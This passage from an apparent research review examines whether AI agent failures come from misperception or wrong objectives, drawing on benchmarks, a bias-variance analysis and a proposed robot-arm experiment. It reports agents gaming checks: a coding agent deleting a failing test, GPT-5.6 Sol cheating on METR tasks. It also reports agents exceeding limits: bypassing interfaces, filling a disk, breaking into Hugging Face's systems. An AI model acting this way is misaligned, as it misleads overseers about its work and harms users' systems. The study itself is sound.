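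Researchers can change the form of the input. A task in plain text leaves little to misperceive. When Gopher was asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" even though the prompt contained the number. Perceptual failures return when an agent has to interpret screens, games or rooms.

### The same task in words and in video

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 200 tasks, with either a written request or a video. The agents worked on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In one example, a person preparing a snack wants more of the tortillas they are using. The written request states the final requirements in full. With the video, filmed by a camera the person wears, the agent has to identify the tortillas itself. The websites and the correct outcome are the same in both versions.

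On average, the models succeeded in 86.1% of tasks with written requests, 64.2% when they received the whole video in advance, and 63.4% when the video arrived while they worked. To find out why they failed, Chen and colleagues had a language model label each failure by the earliest error that the agent never corrected, and a person decided some unclear cases. These are the counts for four of the models, out of 800 runs per column:

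| Earliest uncorrected error | Written request | Video in advance | Video during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a detail that the video contradicts (perception) | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Guessed at an unclear request or followed an outdated one (intent) | 0 | 103 | 91 |
| Chose a listing that doesn't fit the request (linking) | 74 | 111 | 112 |
| Mishandled or failed to check the change on the website | 8 | 15 | 24 |
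| No label | 48 | 74 | 81 |
| All failures | 130 | 336 | 341 |

Perception accounts for only about 13% of the labelled failures in either video column. Most of the extra labelled failures are errors of intent, which resemble goal failures because the agent competently buys something the user didn't want. But the written requests were unlikely to produce such errors, because Chen and colleagues had already resolved every ambiguity and change of mind in them, so the video versions add a need for interpretation as well as pictures.

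Another experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate misread inputs from wrong objectives. In 30 of the tasks, a later scene in the video may change which product is right. They ran three models on these tasks with the video alone, then with an alert when the scene changed, and then with both the alert and an accurate written description of the scene. The last column below gives the success rate on the same tasks with a written request.

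| Model | Video alone | With alert | With alert and description | Written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 83.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 73.3% |

An accurate description of the scene closed about a quarter of the gap to the last column for Terra and DeepSeek, and less than a tenth for Kimi. It should have closed most of the gap if the models had mainly misread the scene. These fractions are rough because there were only 30 tasks with one attempt at each, and the gains for Terra and Kimi amount to a single task. But the models seem to have had more trouble working out what the scene meant for the request than seeing it. The descriptions also caused some new errors. DeepSeek sometimes chose a newly visible object instead of the requested one, much as π0 went for the orange when told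 to move the orange juice.

An agent can also get the correct result by guessing. In one task, the user asks for the candy right next to a blue bag, but there is candy on both sides. Terra asked which one the user meant. Three other models put the left-hand candy in the cart without asking, and it happened to be the right one. All four runs count as successes. Chen and colleagues audited 78 successful runs and found that in 69 of them the agent had made its final choice while at least two readings of the request were still possible. Like the CoinRun agent on its training levels, these agents succeeded but might have failed if the target had been different.

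### How often perception is to blame

The share of failures caused by perception depends heavily on how precisely the agent has to see. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) reports that perception caused 4% of GPT-4o's failures in simulated household tasks where the model chose high-level actions, but 33% in simulated tasks where it had to position a robot gripper. In most of that 33%, the model misrecognized objects even though the images had boxes drawn around those objects.

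Planning was the largest category in both environments, at 55% and 44%. But the typical "planning error" with the gripper was a badly estimated position, which would count elsewhere as an execution failure. *Robobench* (2025) similarly attributes 24% of planning failures to "identification errors", a label that covers both confusing two objects and giving an action the wrong parameters.

Newer models still misperceive things. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests them on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and analyses 380 failures by OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Opus and Google's Argon. The models confused, miscounted or overlooked objects in 36 cases and misjudged an angle, length or offset in 29. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photograph, checked it, judged it level and submitted it 3° off. These 65 errors make up 17% of the failures. Argon made 36 of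 them and Astra made nine.

Studies of agents that operate ordinary software tend to attribute more failures to other causes than to misread inputs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 122 of them to be genuine failures by the agent. Of those 122, 35.2% were failures of planning, 39.3% of verification and feedback, and 13.9% of execution and grounding. Only nine came from choosing the wrong control or the wrong place to click.

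However, this breakdown has no separate category for perception. The most common single error, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent may have failed to read the page, or read it correctly and clicked anyway, and the label "verification" covers both cases.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has a category for perception errors, but its annotators could tag a run with several errors. They tagged reasoning and planning errors on 86% of failed runs, and many of those runs could also contain misreadings. *AndroidFlux* (2026) classifies first errors on a phone by behaviour alone. Of 312 runs, 47% were classed as stagnation, such as repeating a failed action, 36% as moves in the wrong direction, and 17% as execution errors. The wrong-direction class also includes failures to handle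 system errors. A misread screen could lead to any of the three types of error.

The choice of agent affects the results as much as the choice of categories. In the *AndroidFlux* sample, Google's Gemini Flash stagnated in 76% of its failed runs, while three other sets of runs mostly went in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a much smaller model. Nearly all its failures were errors in controlling the website, and including it raises the share of such errors among all their labelled failures from 8% to 51%.

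Memory is another large source of errors, at least over long tasks. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examines 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini in household tasks. In most kinds of task, the agent's main error was disregarding what it had learned earlier, for example by going to an object's old location. Failures to carry out the right action were uncommon. An agent that returns to the old location might seem to prefer it, as some robot policies did, when it has only lost track of a change.

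These percentages also depend on who labels the failures. Dong and colleagues used two language models as judges, which agreed fairly well on whether a failure was genuine (κ = 0.71) but much less on its cause (κ = 0.41). People then reviewed every run on which the two disagreed. *TuringSpace* reached κ = 0.88 between a model and a person, using a fixed order of checks to settle borderline cases. That makes its labels more repeatable, though a different order might have moved some cases to another category. Dong and colleagues also found that the agent wasn't at fault in 23 of the 150 runs, because the scorer had rejected a good result or the task was broken.

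### Seeing correctly and still acting wrongly

Some failures look like perception errors even though the agent read the image correctly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. The agents could see its close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time they clicked. A faster encoder might help here, but a more accurate one wouldn't help much.

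A model may also fail to use what it has represented when it acts. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, tested this in a small game where two characters hold levers that open gates and a third has to pass through. They showed four vision-language models a few frames and asked whether a character should release its lever. The models nearly always answered no, whatever the character had seen. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal features could recover what the character had seen with 78% to 94% accuracy.

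Majumdar and colleagues then pushed the features in the direction the classifier had found. This changed the models' answers about what the character had seen but barely changed their answers about what it should do, so the models evidently used the information, but not to choose an action. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. Keeping hold of the lever was also the safe choice and the right one in most scenes, so always giving that answer did fairly well without reasoning about the other characters.

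### Reward hacking, misgeneralization and drift

An agent that sees perfectly well can acquire the wrong objective in several ways. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent deletes the test that detects the bug. The cause could be any of these:

- **Reward hacking:** in training, the agent earned reward whenever no test failed, so deleting tests paid off and it learned to do that.
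- **Goal misgeneralization:** in training, the tests were read-only and only a genuine repair earned reward. The agent learned to get rid of failing tests, and the difference appeared when it was first able to edit them.
- **Goal drift:** the programmer told the agent to leave the tests alone. It did so for the first hundred steps, then gradually stopped following the instruction.

The distinction matters for the conjecture because pretraining should affect these cases differently. If the reward fits "repair the bug" and "get rid of failing tests" equally well, better general features might lead the agent to learn the first. But if the reward favours deleting tests, better features can't correct the reward, and a more capable agent will probably find more ways to exploit it. Someone who sees only the deleted test can't tell the cases apart without knowing what earned reward in training, which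 developers seldom publish in enough detail.

Goal drift is easier to test from outside because the experimenter sets the goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest test, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text. A drifting agent may therefore be continuing a pattern from its own recent actions without having adopted a new goal.

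In *OSWorld 2.0*, drift rarely takes up more than 2% of the agents' activity, but time is a poor measure of harm because an agent can delete a file in one step. Agents can also hold on to an old goal for too long. In 98 of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the user changes the request partway through. DeepSeek succeeded in 73.5% of these when the change arrived while it was working, but in only 53.1% when the change arrived after it had finished. In most of the tasks it failed only because of the later timing, DeepSeek understood the new request and found a suitable new item, but left the old one selected as well.

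Agents that get stuck sometimes use methods the user might not accept. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden information from applications in about 14%. Many users wouldn't mind an agent reading a number from a web page's code, so not all of these cases show a wrong objective. But in one run, the agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. It had read the number correctly but put finishing the task ahead of keeping the computer usable.

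### What one rule about cheating can change

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR calls none of these estimates robust.

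Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so rule-breaking runs must have been common enough to dominate the result. Scoring these runs as failures groups them with runs in which the model got stuck, even though cheating successfully can take a lot of skill.

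These runs are harder to classify under the stricter definition of goal failure, which requires that the model could have completed the task honestly. The *OSWorld 2.0* runs suggest that agents often take shortcuts because they have met an obstacle. If cheating is most common on tasks the model can't do, many cheating runs would count as capability failures under that definition, however purposeful they look. The practical risk is the same under either classification. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

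### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model fails in the same way each time, without sorting the failures by cause. They argue that a model that fails consistently may be pursuing a wrong goal, while one whose failures vary is more of a "hot mess", whose mistakes serve no goal.

To measure this, they give one model the same question at least 30 times. The runs differ in the random choices the model makes as it writes and, for multiple-choice questions, in the worked examples that come first. Hägele and colleagues then split the error:

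error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error across all questions that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if there is error but no bias.

Two hypothetical models each answer the same four-option question ten times. The correct answer is A. To calculate the error, we write each answer as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and use squared distances.

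| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice, B eight times | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A twice, B three times, C three times, D twice | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 46% |

In the top row, the average answer is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, while the correct answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Bias² is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, and the remaining 0.32 of the error is variance. Both models are wrong eight times out of ten, but the one that keeps choosing B is more consistent. Hägele and colleagues use a different, probability-based distance for their main multiple-choice results, and they report similar patterns with squared distances.

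### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. All the models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected.

Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones were considerably less consistent, though about equally accurate. This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the link, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. Uncertainty about the answer may lead to both.

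Instructing a model to reason for longer improved performance and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence, perhaps because the model had more opportunity to correct itself. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

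As Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily, which is roughly the reverse of competently pursuing a wrong goal. But every training example came from a program with the correct objective, with no competing proxy. Similarly, we wouldn't expect a CoinRun agent to learn the wrong goal if the coin had been in a different place on every training level.

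The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail inconsistently on complex tasks, in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. This would count against the conjecture if inconsistent failures meant that the systems had no wrong goal, but the study's measure of inconsistency can't establish that. The frontier models in the study also date from 2025, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

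### Why bias isn't the same as a wrong goal

Whether a model fails consistently and why it fails are separate matters. All four combinations of the two are possible:

| | Same failure each time (mostly bias) | Different outcomes each time (mostly variance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Misread input** | A model overlooks the same button in every run | A model reads a blurred digit as 3 in one run and 8 in the next |
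| **Wrong objective** | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | A coding agent deletes the failing test in some runs and repairs the bug in others |

Lack of skill can produce bias too. For the programming problems, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If a model can't fix a certain bug, its code fails the same test every time, and that failure counts entirely as bias, even though the model may have been trying to do exactly what the user wanted.

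Purposeful failures, by contrast, can count mostly as variance. Suppose an agent fails with probability *q* and buys the same wrong product every time it fails. With the squared distances used above, bias² is 2*q*² and variance is 2*q*(1 − *q*), so incoherence is 1 − *q*. An agent that buys the wrong product in 90% of runs is 10% incoherent, and one that buys it in 10% of runs is 90% incoherent, even though its failures are just as purposeful.

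A model that becomes more accurate can thus become more incoherent without any change in how it fails. This may explain part of the trend on the hardest questions, where the larger Qwen3 models also made fewer errors. It can't explain the link with reasoning length, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took more reasoning. Lower accuracy by itself should have made them less incoherent.

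Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. Goal misgeneralization would contribute to the first part and reward hacking to the second. The researchers believe the training objective fitted their test questions well, so their results provide little evidence about the kind of cheating METR had to score. They worry that badly specified objectives could come to dominate the errors of more capable models as the other sources of error shrink. However, this division doesn't isolate wrong goals, since a model that always misreads its input also departs from its training objective.

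*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) finds that vision-language models used as "readers", which report the elements in an image, misread the same elements in one episode after another. Repeated errors were much more common than they would be if errors were independent for the Qwen3-VL readers, and somewhat more common for InternVL3-8B.

Each element's own history also helped predict the next error. A predictor that used only the error rates of similar elements had an AUC of 0.827, which is the probability that it ranks a misread element above a correctly read one. Adding the element's history raised this to 0.981. In most misreadings, the reader missed the element altogether. An agent relying on a reader that always missed the "Decline" button would accept every offer, just as an agent whose encoder misses coins runs past them.

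## Experiments that could settle the question

An experiment could show whether pretraining changes which goals agents learn or only makes wrong goals easier to see by comparing agents that start from pretrained weights with agents that start from random ones, and recording which target each agent pursues. The design below uses a simulated robot arm because researchers control everything it sees in training and can usually tell from its movements which target it is pursuing.

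### The task and its proxies

In one possible experiment, a robot arm is told to pick up one of five objects on a table (a mug, a bowl, a banana, a sponge or a torch) and put it on a tray. During training, each object is always in the same place. If the mug is always at the back left, "take the mug" and "take whatever is at the back left" require the same movements, so the demonstrations fit both rules equally well. Training also covers grasping every object and reaching every place, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the explanation if the arm later goes to the wrong object.

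Two other versions of the task use different proxies. In one, the objects move around but keep their colours, so the mug is always the red thing. In the other, the instruction asks for a particular striped mug and no other cup appears in training, so "take the cup" works just as well. Pretraining may affect these proxies differently, since the rule about cups depends much more on visual knowledge than the rule about places does.

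The demonstrations fit both rules, so the researchers choose which one to call the goal. An encoder that makes shape easier to use than colour will seem to improve the agent's goals if the researchers wanted mugs, and to worsen them if they wanted red things. Without pretraining, Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour, whereas Brown and Young found that shape tended to influence their agents more. Researchers should therefore report how often each group of policies follows shape, colour or place, as well as the rate of goal failures.

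### Eight groups of policies

Every policy has the same network, made up of a visual encoder, a language model and a small action module. Only the starting weights differ:

- Random: the encoder and the language model both start from random weights.
- Vision only: the encoder has learned from photographs without labels or captions, and the language model is random.
- Image and text: the encoder has learned to match photographs with captions, and the language model is random.
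- Full VLM: the encoder and the language model both come from a trained vision-language model.

Each of the four is tested with the encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned, which makes eight groups. The language model and the action module train in all eight. The frozen random encoder will probably produce a poor policy, but it shows how much the rest of the network can do with arbitrary features.

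Public encoders differ in size, design and training images. Jones and colleagues point out that they couldn't control model size without pretraining their own models. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to pretrain encoders of the same design on the same images, some with captions and some without.

The action module should start from random weights in every group. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA*, copied the last layers of a policy's language model into its action module. This raised success from 72.7% to 79.8% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, without changing the architecture. In the proposed experiment, only the full VLM has trained language layers to copy, so copying them would give that group a second advantage.

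None of the groups should have trained on other robot tasks, either. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then on another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. A policy with earlier robot training could retain old goals as well as useful features.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' pipeline would suit most of these experiments. It adds less than 1% new parameters to a VLM and gives the policy no information about the arm's joints, so the policy can't work out its next movement from the arm's position. They also avoided the random sampling that many action expert modules use, because it made results fluctuate between late checkpoints (saved copies of the policy).

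All groups get the same demonstrations, number of training steps and image alterations. They can't all have the same learning rate, since a rate low enough to preserve a pretrained encoder may be too low for a randomly initialised one. Researchers should choose each group's learning rate and checkpoint using only ordinary scenes, because choosing the checkpoint that does best once goal and proxy disagree would favour policies that happened to learn the intended goal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report the best result across checkpoints, which is reasonable when the aim is to estimate how well a policy can do.

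The researchers also need to confirm that a policy can learn the task from the proxy alone. They could replace the five objects with identical grey blocks and train a few policies on the same movements. If these policies do almost as well in ordinary scenes as those trained with the original objects, location alone is enough to solve the task. Lian and colleagues did a similar check using a policy without instructions, with the scene as the proxy.

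### Four test conditions

After training, every policy attempts the same set of scenes under four conditions:

| | Objects in their usual places | Named object swapped with another |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar table and lighting** | No shift | Proxy separated from goal |
| **New table and lighting** | Appearance changed | Both changes |

Each episode gets one of four scores: intended task completed, proxy task completed, right target approached but task not completed, or none of these. When the objects are in their usual places, completing the proxy task also completes the intended one, so the episode counts as a success.

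An arm that reaches for the object in the mug's old place but drops it would be scored as "none of these". That score would hide a clumsy policy's wrong goal, so the researchers should also record the first object the gripper approaches. Some contacts will be accidental. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by adding an invisible object to their mazes. The agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the goal, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference.

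Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their agents did on the proxy goal, which they never used for training. The agents did well on it even when they failed at the true goal, which suggests that the low scores came from a wrong goal, not from incompetence. Researchers could also apply the stricter definition of goal failure by fine-tuning a copy of each policy on a few swapped scenes and checking whether it quickly learns to take the named object.

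### Matching competence

To account for masking, every swapped scene needs a control scene with the same table and lighting but the objects in their usual places. The researchers should use success in the control scenes to measure competence separately for each combination of table and lighting, because two policies can perform equally well in the training scene and very differently in a new one.

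Suppose a from-scratch policy succeeds in 30% of the twin scenes in new lighting and completes the proxy task in 12% of the swapped ones. If swapping the objects doesn't make the task harder, the policy goes to the wrong object in 40% of its competent episodes. A pretrained policy with the same preference that succeeds in 80% of the twin scenes should complete the proxy task in 32% of the swapped ones. Better perception alone therefore increases proxy completions in proportion to competence. If pretrained policies consistently complete the proxy task more often than this proportion predicts, they have a stronger preference for the proxy.

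Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison for image classifiers. For their artificial tints, they got the line by testing a single from-scratch model at different stages of training. Checkpoints of robot policies would also provide pairs with equal competence. The match is imperfect because a pretrained policy taken halfway through training and a fully trained from-scratch one have had different amounts of practice, and the rules a network learns early may not be the ones it ends up with.

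Matching from-scratch and pretrained policies on competence is only possible if the from-scratch policies can learn the task. The from-scratch policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained did so badly on CALVIN and SimplerEnv that few pretrained policies would match them. The task therefore has to be fairly easy. Jones and colleagues' tabletop task would qualify, since their from-scratch agents had the highest average score in its training scene.

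### What three hypotheses predict

Pretraining could cause more goal failures, merely expose those that capability failures had hidden, or reduce both perceptual and goal failures. The invented figures below assume that the from-scratch policy pursues the proxy in 40% of its competent episodes. For the pretrained policy, this rate rises to 60%, stays at 40% or falls to 20%. All three versions of the pretrained policy perceive equally well.

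| Per 100 episodes | From scratch | Pretraining causes more | Merely exposes | Reduces both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift: successes | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Appearance changed: successes | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Proxy separated: proxy task completed | 36 | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Both changes: proxy task completed | 12 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Both changes: goal failures as a share of all failures | 15% | 71% | 62% | 44% |
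| Both changes: proxy task as a share of competent episodes | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

When the lighting is unfamiliar and the proxy is separated from the goal, proxy completions and the share of failures due to a wrong goal rise under every hypothesis, even the one in which pretraining halves the preference for the proxy. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish the hypotheses using only these two figures from this condition. They could do so by separating the proxy while keeping the lighting familiar, because all the policies are equally competent in that condition, or by measuring the rate of proxy completions among competent episodes.

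Image classifiers provide some evidence for two of the hypotheses. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour usually matched the label. A ResNet-18 without pretraining relied on the colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also reports that models trained from scratch depended more on shortcuts. Both results fit the hypothesis that pretraining reduces goal failures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, gained almost nothing from pretraining when a tint stopped matching the label, which fits the mere exposure hypothesis better.

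The disagreement may arise because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the pretrained ResNet already had features for the right answer. The robot experiment could test this by using invented objects in some runs. If pretraining improves the choice of target only for mugs and bananas, its benefit comes from features for those objects rather than a general tendency to learn better goals.

All the groups might follow the proxy almost every time, leaving no difference to measure. This is a realistic risk, since SmolVLA almost never ended near the named object in the multi-object picking test with held-out pairs. If this happens, the researchers could add swapped scenes to the training data, a few at a time, and compare how many each group needs before it starts to follow the names.

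### How many training runs

Suppose goal failures make up 30% of failures in one group and 50% in another. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these shares and *p̄* their average. The number of independent failures needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives about 93 failures per group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356 per group. The same formula applies to the share of competent episodes in which the agent goes to the proxy, which is the better measure here.

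A single policy can produce 93 failures in an afternoon, but they aren't independent. If training happened to give that policy a preference for places, most of its failures will show the same preference. Let *m* be the number of failures from each training run and ρ the correlation between failures from the same run. Then a run's failures carry as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 failures per run, this gives:

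| Correlation within a run (ρ) | Independent failures that one run is worth | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 93 |

More test episodes hardly help once ρ is substantial. At ρ = 0.3, collecting 500 failures from each run instead of 50 reduces the number of runs needed only from 30 to 29. Three runs per group, a common number in this field, would provide about as much information as ten independent failures.

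Nobody knows ρ for pretrained robot policies, but a pilot with ten or so runs per group would give a rough estimate. If the average goal share is 40%, a ρ of 0.3 means that the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Goals can vary this way even when success rates are stable, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's equally competent agents preferred different objects depending on the seed. Sun, Xia and colleagues did find stable success rates when they trained two policies five times each. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, close to the sampling error of a single test.

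Training thirty policies from the same pretrained encoder tests only one pretraining run, and another encoder pretrained in the same way might favour different features. It would be safer to pretrain, for example, five encoders of each kind and train six policies from each encoder.

This is a lot of computing, but not out of proportion to what researchers already do. Sun, Xia and colleagues trained 63 configurations, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 100 training and evaluation experiments, though both teams spread their runs over many design choices. Sixty runs would be enough to compare two groups at ρ = 0.3, so it makes sense to start with the random and full VLM groups, both fine-tuned, and add the other six groups if those two differ.

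### A causal check inside the network

When the arm goes to the mug's old place, the policy may have lost the ability to find the mug, or it may have found the mug and gone elsewhere. Even careful scoring of the episode doesn't show which happened. To tell, researchers can block part of the network and see whether the arm changes its target.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* did this with π0.5, in which the instruction can affect the movements by two routes. It can influence the image features that the action expert uses, or the action expert can use the instruction directly. When the target was moved, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy could therefore locate the moved object to some extent, but the direct route pulled the arm towards the object's old position. With π0, neither block produced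 any reaches to the moved object, which suggests that π0 could not locate it.

In the proposed experiment, researchers would block each route in turn in every group. If blocking the direct route sends many pretrained policies to the named object but few from-scratch ones, some of the from-scratch group's apparent goal failures are probably perceptual. If the block changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because a policy can have some ability to find the object and still not reach it. Even with the direct route blocked, π0.5 missed the moved object in 136 of the 200 episodes.

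The colour version needs a different intervention, because colour reaches the action module through the same image features as shape. Researchers could find the part of the features that encodes the mug's colour and replace it with another object's colour value, without changing the image. If the arm changes its target after this replacement but not after random changes of the same size, colour was determining the target.

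### The same task as text and as images

Language-model agents have no useful counterpart trained from scratch, but researchers can vary how hard the input is to perceive. For example, they could fine-tune a VLM to buy products in a simulated shop where the right product always comes first on the page during training. Half of the pages would be shown as text and half as screenshots, with the same products, prices and order in both. The test would use the same four conditions. A new page design would change the appearance, and moving the right product further down the page would separate the proxy from the goal.

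If misreadings have been hiding a wrong goal, the agent should buy the first product more often with text than with screenshots, but the wrong product should make up about the same share of its completed purchases in both. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they compared written requests with video, but their written requests also removed ambiguities in the video.

The two formats could also give different results because the order of products may be easier to use in a text list than in a screenshot. The researchers should therefore train some agents on text alone and test them on screenshots, and train others on screenshots alone and test them on text. An agent that learned from text and still buys the first product in screenshots has a rule that doesn't depend on the format.

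This experiment tests masking but not the effect of pretraining. To test that effect, researchers could start from checkpoints saved at different stages of a model's pretraining and see whether the agents' choice of product changes, much as RoBERTa's preference for linguistic features did.

### Testbeds that could be adapted

Several existing set-ups contain parts of the design, but none of those below has all four of the features it needs:

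| Set-up | Compares kinds of pretraining | Changes appearance | Separates goal from proxy | Records the agent's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and coloured-shape mazes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tabletop arm and driving | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Walkers and ant mazes with distractors | Yes | Yes, in training too | No | No |
| Picking one of five objects | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Robot policies built from different VLMs | Yes | Partly | No | No |
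| Photographs with artificial tints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not an agent |

The mazes are the easiest place to start. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, so the scoring is ready to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut one training run from 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes. At that speed, eight groups of 30 runs would take 160 GPU hours, although a large pretrained encoder would be slower. The objects would also need to change, because an encoder trained on photographs would recognize little in flat crosses and diamonds.

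Jones and colleagues' tabletop setup already has frozen and fine-tuned encoders and a severe change in appearance. It lacks a second object that the arm could pick up by mistake, a record of what the arm reaches for, and an encoder trained from scratch with the same design as the pretrained ones.

The ant mazes come from Ortiz and colleagues' dataset, in which a simulated four-legged body walks to a green sphere at a random position. Researchers could create a position proxy from the existing recordings by training only on episodes in which the sphere is in one part of the maze, then testing with it elsewhere. They could also add a group of policies that work from the simulator's exact state, as in the original study. That group would help measure execution failures, but its goals might not be comparable with the other groups' because exact coordinates make a rule about position especially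 easy to learn.

Emukpere and colleagues' five-object table needs the fewest changes for the full robot experiment. Its automated demonstrators can work with any object positions the researchers choose, and its held-out pairs already separate goal from proxy. It still needs a group trained from scratch, a change of appearance, and a record of which wrong object the arm grasps.
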